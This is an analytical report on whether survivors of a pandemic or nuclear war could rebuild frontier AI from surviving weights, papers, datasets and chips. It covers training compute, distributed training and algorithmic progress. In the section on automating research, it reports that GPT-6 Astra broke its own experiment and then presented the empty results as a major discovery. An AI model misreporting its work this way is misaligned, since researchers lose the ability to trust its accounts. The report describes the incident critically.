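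K3.1 Pro could do some of the training work itself. On PostTrain Bench, which tests how well an AI system can improve another model through further training, it scored 36.5, compared with 44.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Survivors would still have to supply good data, and most open releases are weak on data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none fully met the data requirements in the standard definition of open-source AI. Survivors could build on K3.1 Pro, but they could not repeat its original training from what Moonshot has published.

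## Would survivors know how to build frontier AI?

Training a frontier model from scratch takes four kinds of know-how: methods published in papers and technical reports, open code, methods and data that companies keep secret, and skills that exist only in the people who do the work.

Published papers would be the easiest to save. A technical report is only a few megabytes, and copies are on computers all over the world. What survivors could build from one depends on how much its authors disclosed.

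### What a technical report reveals

DeepSeek published an unusually full report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), along with the weights of two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. The report describes V4-Pro's design in detail, including its 61 layers, the 384 experts in each layer (of which the routing step picks 6 per token), and the equations for the new components.

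The account of the training is just as specific. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, starting with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthening them in steps to a million. The account names the algorithm that adjusted the weights and gives the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, and taught a single model to imitate them all. A long section on hardware explains how to divide the work among many chips and keep them calculating while they exchange data.

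Some of the most useful pages of DeepSeek's report describe sudden jumps in the model's error during training. When DeepSeek went back to an earlier saved version, the jumps returned. It traced them to extreme values in the experts, which the routing step seemed to make worse. DeepSeek found two remedies. The first was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which made training about 20 per cent slower, so the software did this only for a while after each jump. The second was to limit certain values to between −10 and 10. DeepSeek does not fully understand why either works, but survivors with the report could copy both. Without it, they might lose weeks of a large cluster's time.

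DeepSeek discloses much less about its data. It names only broad categories, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and describes its filtering in a few sentences, so nobody else could reconstruct the mixture. For most settings it gives the value it chose but not the trials that led to it, and no section covers designs that it tried and abandoned. The best settings change with the size of the model. DeepSeek's highest learning rate, for example, was 0.00027 for the smaller V4-Flash and 0.0002 for V4-Pro. Survivors training a model of another size would have to find their own values through experiments.

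### Open code

Free software covers nearly the whole process. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, Nvidia's Megatron can spread training over thousands of GPUs, and vLLM runs the finished model. Ai2, an American nonprofit, publishes training code, data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. The Olmo models trail the best open-weight models, but the published material includes a working example of every main stage.

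Many programmers keep copies of such code on their own machines, so most of it would probably survive. A deliberate archive would be more dependable, but the best-known one predates most of the software that current models need. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, created it in 2020 by storing a snapshot of public projects on film in a disused mine in Svalbard.

Code written for one kind of chip may not work on another. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers ran V4-Flash on AMD's MI250, an accelerator from 2021. The model stores most of its weights in a 4-bit format that the MI250 has no circuits for, and the engineers had to restore correct output as well as improve speed. Four MI250s eventually produced about 89 tokens a second for one user and about 1,300 for 64 users at once. Old accelerators can therefore run a recent model well, but survivors might need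 a specialist to make this work.

### How much do the secrets matter?

Anthropic evidently thinks its unpublished knowledge is valuable. In the autumn of 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It described the removed material as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is only moderate evidence that the secrets matter, because a company loses little by redacting too much.

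Secrets also tend to spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months, some with much less computation. Developers also adopt published ideas quickly. In late 2024, according to Interconnects, academics introduced a more efficient way for models to handle long texts, and by mid-2026 developers were using versions of it in frontier models.

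The average gap of about four months between open and closed models also suggests that most methods spread or that other developers rediscover them. But open developers could distil closed models, which survivors might be unable to do. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) attributed much of open models' progress to distillation, though Lambert's newsletter later judged that distillation had contributed fairly little to Kimi K3. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can cut the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

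If the closed models shut down, the outputs that other developers had saved would remain. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas developers have taught DeepSeek R1's reasoning skills to other models with about 4 billion. Survivors with an archive like MiniMax's could train models on it for years, though it would help them catch up with the old frontier more than surpass it.

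Survivors would also lose informal sources of knowledge. Researchers carry what they know to new employers, and Lambert describes people in Silicon Valley discussing their companies' latest technical secrets with friends. A rival's success shows that an idea is worth pursuing. After o1, other companies knew that training a model to reason could work, even before they knew exactly how OpenAI had done it. Survivors trying to go beyond the old frontier would have no such example to follow.

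Even with all this help, MiniMax and its competitor Zhipu AI use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. The final run therefore accounts for only a small part of the computation needed to develop a new model. If experiments took three times as much computation as the final run, a cluster that could complete the run in two months would need eight months for the whole project. Survivors would need even more computation, on scarce chips, to rediscover unpublished methods that were lost with their inventors.

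### Skill that nobody wrote down

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone. Those that built a working laser had all been in contact with people who already had one, and even the builders did not always know which details mattered.

AI should be easier to reproduce than a laser, because people can copy a program exactly and test most ideas on a small model within hours. Very large training runs are harder to learn from a manual. Few people have managed one on tens of thousands of chips, and practising is expensive. An experienced engineer may be able to tell whether an odd reading is harmless or the start of a failure that will waste a week. Reporting on a visit to Moonshot, Interconnects also credited Kimi K3's quality partly to the skill and motivation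 of individuals, which survivors could not get from documents.

Some of this knowledge is now being published. There have been few good public instructions for post-training, but Lambert has finished a book on it.

A skill is more likely to outlast a pandemic if more people share it. Suppose three people at a company have a skill and a pandemic kills half the population at random. The chance that all three die is one in eight. If the company depends on ten such skills, each held by a different three people, the chance that it keeps all ten is (7/8)¹⁰, or about one in four. The survivors could relearn the lost skills, but perhaps only after some serious mistakes.

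A nuclear war would be worse for expertise than for hardware, because most frontier researchers live in or near a few big cities, including San Francisco, Beijing and London. A rural data center could survive intact with nobody nearby who had ever trained a large model.

Some expertise exists outside the countries most likely to be at war. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 250 billion parameters that performs about as well as the strongest open-weight models of similar size. Its developers took only about 2.3 per cent of its parameters from their previous model, so they trained nearly all of it from scratch. Teams like this one could probably train a good model without American or Chinese colleagues, although they have not shown that they could train one at the frontier.

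### Could surviving models replace missing experts?

AI models already do much of the work of AI research. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks the models usually do at least as well as skilled people who tried the same tasks.

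Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work was automated. A weakness of this method is that Claude was rating itself. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

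METR's study of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

Results are less encouraging on tests of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work and judged them as it would an employee. In one experiment, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the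 runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a major discovery about the models it was testing.

Newer models did somewhat better. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 met an average of 82 per cent of Epoch AI's requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent, but none of the six models tested reached the employee standard on any task. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, when doing research, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important results.

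Records of everyday use also suggest that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. The estimates based on METR's benchmark data were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. Part of the difference may come from the requests rather than the models, since real requests are often vague and some may be impossible.

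All these results concern closed models, which survivors might not have. We can roughly estimate what they imply for open-weight models from how far those lag behind. If the best open-weight model in December 2026 was four months behind, it matched the closed models of August, when Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research. If it was ten months behind, as some private benchmarks suggest, it matched those of February, when the share was under 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, if closed models had a 27-hour time horizon, an open-weight model would have one of about 12 hours if it was four months behind and about 4 hours if it was ten months behind.

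Open models may be weakest in the areas where survivors would most need the experts they lack. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its open model is among the best on many coding and agent benchmarks, but that the model's main shortcoming is expert-level scientific reasoning.

The studies of Anthropic also involved experienced researchers, who chose the problems and could catch mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's. A few such people with a good open model could probably do the work of a much larger team. Ordinary programmers could use the same model to explain papers, write training code and watch for faults, and would probably manage to train a working model of their own. They would be less likely than experienced researchers to notice a flawed experiment or choose a promising new direction, so reaching the frontier would take them longer and use more chip time.

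### Would the training data survive?

Pre-training requires trillions of tokens of text, which survivors could get without a working internet. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has saved copies of web pages since 2008, and researchers have turned its archive into datasets ready for training. Other groups have collected computer code.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | 24 TB hard disks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
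| DCLM-Pool | Web text with little filtering | 240 trillion tokens, 370 TB compressed | 16 |
| FineWeb | Filtered English web text | At least 15 trillion tokens, about 44 TB | 2 |
| The Stack v2 | Computer code | About 900 billion tokens after filtering, 67.5 TB before | 3 |

FineWeb alone holds more than the 10 trillion tokens used to train Solar Open 2, though it lacks the Korean text and much of the specialised material. FineWeb is less than half the size of the dataset DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. DCLM-Pool is seven times as large as DeepSeek's dataset, but most of it is repetitive or of poor quality, and its creators kept only about 4 trillion tokens in their filtered version. Survivors could filter it differently, perhaps using an open-weight model to judge the pages, though this would take more chip time.

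These datasets are small enough to keep in a cupboard, but nobody seems to know how many full copies exist. Common Crawl's main archive is in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia, close enough to Washington to be at serious risk in a nuclear war. Some downloads are also incomplete. The main download of The Stack v2, for example, contains a list of files, and users have to fetch the code itself from a separate archive. Survivors would be most likely to find usable copies at the training clusters, because developers normally store data close to the chips that read it.

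An old copy of the web would lack recent events, but a model could still learn language, programming and science from it. It might even be cleaner than a new copy, since older copies contain fewer mass-produced, machine-written pages. DeepSeek filters out such pages because they can make a model worse.

The material for later training would be much harder to replace. Developers pay experts to write examples and build practice tasks, and Interconnects puts Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars. Most of that material is private and could disappear with the companies that hold it. Survivors could have an open-weight model write new exercises in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In medicine or engineering, they would often need experts to check the answers.

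## What could a surviving cluster train?

If survivors have the data and know-how, how long a training run takes depends on how much arithmetic it needs and how fast their chips can do it:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

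total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token. In August 2026 Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18.75 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for this run. That is close to the project's own figure of about 2.7 × 10²⁴, as reported in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

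### From chips to years

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run of known size. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the 40 per cent of peak speed assumed earlier, which allows for time chips spend waiting for data and for one another, each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days to repeat Grok 4's training. With 10,000 chips it would take four years, and with 1,000 it would take 40. One per cent of the stock operating at the end of 2025, or 160,000 H100e, could do it in three months if all the chips were in one place.

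The biggest runs of 2026 were probably much larger, but their developers have not published the figures. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Such a run is physically possible, since Colossus 2 could do nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

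Good models can also be trained with far less computation. By the formula, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, took about 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total.

| H100s in one place | Run like V4-Pro's (10²⁵) | Run like Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶) | Possible run of late 2026 (5 × 10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 months | 40 years | 400 years |
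| 10,000 | 4 weeks | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2 weeks | 145 days |

These times may be too short. Marin planned to spend about three months training on 11 racks of 72 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. That works out at 1.7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100e, less than half the speed assumed in the table. Mixtures of experts are hard to run efficiently because each chip has to keep sending tokens to the chips that hold the right experts.

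Chip failures would stretch the longest runs further. If chips fail at a rate λ and nobody replaces them, a run that would take T years on the full cluster takes

−ln(1 − λT) ÷ λ

years. At a failure rate of 10 per cent a year, a four-year run takes about five years. A 40-year run never finishes, because each chip does only ten years of work on average before it fails. A reserve of stored chips would help, but few survivors would want to wait that long anyway. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are already uneconomic. One reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. With the fabs closed there would be no better chips to wait for, so survivors could justify somewhat longer runs.

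### Which sites are large enough?

At the end of 2025, nine sites in Epoch AI's data had at least 160,000 H100e, all in the United States. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's site near Atlanta, one of the largest, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023, so a single surviving site of this kind could easily repeat the largest runs of a few years earlier.

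More countries had big sites by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expected the DayOne campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia to grow from 280,000 H100e in April to 490,000 in October. At the table's speed, the campus could repeat Grok 4's training in one to two months. Epoch AI also expected a site in the United Arab Emirates to open in December with about 250,000. The largest Chinese site in the data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000. A war that destroyed the big American and Chinese data centres could therefore leave one or two sites large enough for a run like Grok 4's. At the same speed, a late-2026 run would take about ten months at Nusajaya and 19 months in the Emirates.

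### Why distant sites struggle to share a run

Engineers usually divide a large cluster into groups of chips, each with a full copy of the model. Each group processes different text and calculates adjustments to the parameters. The groups average their adjustments before starting the next batch, which keeps the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says chips update one another several times a second.

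Each full set of adjustments has as many numbers as the model has parameters, far too many for an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

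DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then sends only the total change in its parameters, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold. The sites combine these changes into a new shared version and start again from it. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so combining them loses some of what each has learned.

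The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation, so a run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. A simple extrapolation gives about 1.8 times as much for 20 sites and six times as much for 10,000. The three-month run on 160,000 H100e would therefore take between five and six months if the chips were spread across 20 sites.

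Google has since reported a smaller penalty. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Average benchmark scores were 64.1 per cent for models trained with the method and 64.4 per cent for those trained conventionally.

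Benchmark scores can hide small differences, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) noted that few studies had checked how such models perform after fine-tuning. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper on Google's method, says that the method does not hinder later training. The models in its scaling tests had at most 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the result holds for a frontier model.

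### The largest distributed runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed training run over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging compressed changes to the model for about 70 seconds. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5 per cent of the time, even with upload speeds limited to 110 megabits a second. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and training continued as they came and went.

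| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes of 8 H100s | Computing 82 per cent of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Nodes linked over the internet | Not reported |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 nodes of 8 B200s | Computing 94.5 per cent of the time |
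| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | About 65 per cent of normal speed |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way in 2023 on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. The two models used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, but it makes a severe loss of quality unlikely. Distributed training can also go badly. Consilience, which Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the largest distributed pre-training run at the time, scored 24.2 in the same comparison, about what random guessing among four answers would give.

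Larger models have had only short trials. The company behind Orion-100B stopped its trial after two days to save money, having shown that the system worked (Cruz, in *Orion-100B*). 0G, a company that develops a similar system called DiLoCoX, describes its 107-billion-parameter run as a proof of concept. That run lasted 4,000 steps and used a simulated slow connection.

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The gap is due more to a shortage of chips than to slow connections, and Epoch AI thinks much larger runs over the internet are technically feasible. With Covenant's compression, each site's changes to a model the size of V4-Pro would come to about 44 gigabytes, which would take six minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second. Downloading the changes from 19 other sites would take nearly two hours at that speed, or 11 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.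 Surviving data centres could probably manage this if the fibre between them still worked, although nobody has tried this compression on a model so large.

### Small memories, mixed chips and restarts

Every site in a run like Covenant's has to hold the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model as large as V4-Pro takes 26 terabytes of memory at each site, which is the capacity of 320 H100s. Most big data centres could provide that, but many university clusters could not.

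Orion avoided this limit by splitting each copy of the model into 16 stages, with one A100 per stage. The chips passed partial results along the chain, and compression shrank each message from 141 to 2.2 megabytes. The 48 chips processed about 9,000 tokens a second, so a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. Dividing a model this way lets small machines take part, but survivors would still need thousands of them to train a large model in a reasonable time.

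A surviving fleet would also include chips of several generations. In conventional training the fastest chips wait for the slowest. Google tested eight groups of chips from two TPU generations, in which the slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and then added further random variation in speed. When the system waited for every group before each exchange, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When it didn't wait, that rose to 100 per cent but the model became noticeably worse. A short waiting period kept the chips fully busy and restored almost all the quality. The test used a small model and only Google's chips. Combining Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips would be harder, because each needs its own software.

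Google also tried adding chips partway through a run, as survivors might do if they repaired their data centres one by one. In one test, the number of groups rose from 4 to 16 for part of the run, and training took 38 per cent less time. Conventional training with the same extra chips took only 20 per cent less, because it had to stop and reorganise each time the cluster changed.

Failures become a serious problem in very large clusters. Operators regularly save a copy of the model during training. When a chip fails, they remove it, reload the last copy and repeat the lost steps. At the rate of interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would stop about every 30 minutes. If recovering from each stop took five minutes, the cluster would lose a sixth of its time.

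Google simulated harsher conditions, with each chip failing once a year on average. A conventional cluster of 150,000 chips did useful work 72 per cent of the time. That rose to 88 per cent if the cluster could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and to 98 per cent if it was split into eight groups that did not wait for one another. Survivors with unreliable power might therefore split a cluster into such groups even at a single site.

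### Experiments, practice and synthetic data

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments, the same pattern as at MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

OpenAI's capacity grew from about 390,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, which suggests an average of about 900,000 for the year. At 40 per cent of peak speed, half of that capacity could have completed about 11 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. Experiments use chips less efficiently than this, but a leading laboratory still needs much more computing power than a single final run uses.

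Survivors following a published method could manage with fewer experiments. Before its main run, Marin trained four small models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, to predict how the large one would behave. Through them the team found an instability and fixed it in advance. The four models took only about 1 per cent of the main run's computation, but that excludes earlier work. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) lists several other models that the team trained in the previous year. Three of them together took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or more than a tenth of the main run. That is still a modest amount, and Hall wrote that the main run was going "almost boringly well" two weeks after it began.

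Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts, needs a lot of computation after the final pre-training run. Most of the chip time is spent generating the attempts. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the weights.

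Scattered machines are well suited to this work. They can write attempts with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't need constant contact with the training cluster. They are also well suited to writing synthetic data, which is training text that a model produces. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 2 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens, at two operations per active parameter per token. This would take more chip time than the operation count suggests, because chips usually run well below their peak speed when they generate text. A country with one large site and many small ones could use the large site for pre-training and the small ones for practice and data.

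### How many chips each goal needs

Running an existing model takes the least hardware. The requirements for Gemma 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro range from one gaming card to 32 H100s. NVIDIA (2026) describes running frontier-class models on eight linked DGX Sparks, which are small desktop computers.

Adapting a model takes more memory but not necessarily much time. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model by training it on 14.8 billion more tokens, about 1 per cent of its pre-training total. By the formula, this took 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about six days on 32 H100s. The same amount of training for K3.1 Pro would take less than a day on the 560 H100s needed to hold it. A large gain in ability, like DeepSeek's with R1, would take 1,000 H100s a month or two, plus time for experiments.

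Matching the earlier frontier from scratch takes far more computation, and the amount depends on which model counts as the frontier. The estimates below allow a year for the whole project and assume that experiments, practice and synthetic data take three times as much computation as the final run. This ratio is a guess, well above Marin's but below the one implied by OpenAI's spending. The lower estimates assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and the higher ones assume Marin's speed. The power figures for the three projects from scratch assume 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, as in OpenAI's data centres.

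| Goal | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Run an existing model | One gaming card to 32 H100s | Under 50 kilowatts |
| Adapt an existing model | About 50 to 1,000 H100s | Up to 1.5 megawatts |
| Repeat a run like V4-Pro's | 3,000 to 7,000 H100e | 3 to 8 megawatts |
| Repeat a run like Grok 4's | 160,000 to 370,000 H100e | 180 to 410 megawatts |
| Repeat a possible run of late 2026 | 1.6 to 3.7 million H100e | 1.8 to 4.1 gigawatts |

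Many countries could carry out a training run like V4-Pro's without a technology company's largest campus. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public systems in Europe. However, DeepSeek may have relied on private data and many earlier experiments, so matching its computation would not guarantee an equally good model.

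Survivors could repeat one of the largest training runs of late 2026 within a year, including the experiments, only if they controlled several of the biggest sites or could link many smaller ones. Even in the worst war scenario considered earlier, about 4 million H100e would survive. That is enough computing power, but survivors would have to devote 40 to 90 per cent of it to one project, supply the chips with gigawatts of electricity, and connect sites in different countries.

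## Could AI keep improving with no new chips?

AI could keep improving without new chips if methods improved faster than the hardware failed.

Suppose the efficiency of methods grows at a steady rate g while accelerators fail at the rate λ. After t years, effective compute as a share of its level before the catastrophe is

s × e^((g − λ)t)

It regains its old level when this share reaches 1, which takes

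t = ln(1/s) ÷ (g − λ)

years. Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement, so it is 1.10 if efficiency triples every year and 0.26 if it grows by 30 per cent. The table assumes that λ is 10 per cent a year, the upper end of the best guess for well-kept chips.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Half the chips survive | 26 per cent survive | 10 per cent survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 8 months | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
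| 2.1-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.3 years | 4.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 30 per cent | 4.3 years | 8.3 years | 14 years |
| 10 per cent | Never | Never | Never |

If λ, the rate at which chips are lost, exceeds g, the rate at which methods improve, effective compute never recovers. Methods have to improve by about 11 per cent a year to offset the loss of 10 per cent of the chips. In a neglected fleet with a λ of 30 per cent, they would have to improve by 35 per cent a year.

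Survivors who regained the old level of effective compute would still be far behind where the world would have been without the catastrophe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year when better chips, greater spending and better methods all contribute. At that pace, it would have grown about 200-fold in the 2.3 years that the fastest recovery from a 90 per cent loss takes. But these figures describe the capacity to develop models, and survivors with good weights would already have models that the old capacity had produced.

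### How fast have methods improved?

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation it took to reach the same performance in different years. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* analyzed 231 models and found that the computation needed had halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14). That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

Other methods give similar figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year from the falling price of using AI models. It considers only open models, to remove the effect of competition between sellers, and divides out the falling price of hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at four- to fivefold,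 but its ranges run from no improvement to tenfold.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. For each level of ability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training computation so far. By this measure, the computation needed halves every two months. The figure describes how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already achieved, so it matters most to survivors who have only a weak model and want to match the best models from before the catastrophe. Even for them it is probably too optimistic, because they might have no stronger model to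 learn from.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that a better method helps a small developer as much as a large one. Epoch AI lists this assumption among the limitations of *GATE* (2025), its model of AI's effects on the economy. It could be a serious error for survivors, because they would have fewer chips than the developers whose progress the figures describe.

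Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same quality. Most of the improvements cut the computation by less than half, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's researchers had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

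Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 350-fold for those of 2023. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023.

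These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate of 2.8-fold a year.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grew more than fourfold between 2017 and 2023 simply because developers used it on larger computers. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have missed that part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only a 2.6-fold gain to improvements that help equally at every scale. Even if all of these arrived between 2017 and 2023, a developer who stayed at 2017's scale would have gained only about 17 per cent a year. According to rough estimates they take from other studies, better data might have added another threefold gain and better ways of splitting text into tokens another 1.6-fold, which would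 raise the figure to about 50 per cent a year.

By this crude calculation, recovery from a 90 per cent loss of hardware would take about 40 years at 17 per cent a year and about 7 years at 50 per cent.

The estimates for 2023 are very uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs many thousands of times larger. A small error in estimating how the LSTM's performance changes with size would alter them considerably. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. Survivors could look for more gains of this kind without a larger pre-training run.

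A fixed stock of chips could also make new methods harder to discover. An idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, so a group with a few hundred chips could test an idea as important as the transformer and discard it. Survivors with one big site would have an advantage because they could test a promising idea at the scale where they meant to use it.

Some improvements do carry over from small models to larger ones. In training "speedruns", programmers compete to train a model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes most of the improvement in the contest for a medium-sized model to scaling up improvements found in the contest for a small one. Both models are tiny by frontier standards, so this is better evidence that survivors could keep finding useful improvements than that those improvements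 would be large.

### Better methods or better data?

Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that computation doesn't account for. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that the term is misleading because much of this improvement comes from better training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly compared the gains from changing the model and changing the data. They replaced the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with that of Ai2's OLMo-2. They also replaced OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, with UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection. The change of data accounted for more of the gain, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

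If better data has driven most of the progress, survivors with a good dataset would keep the benefit of past work. New data would be harder to get, because a damaged economy would produce much less text and could spare fewer experts to write examples.

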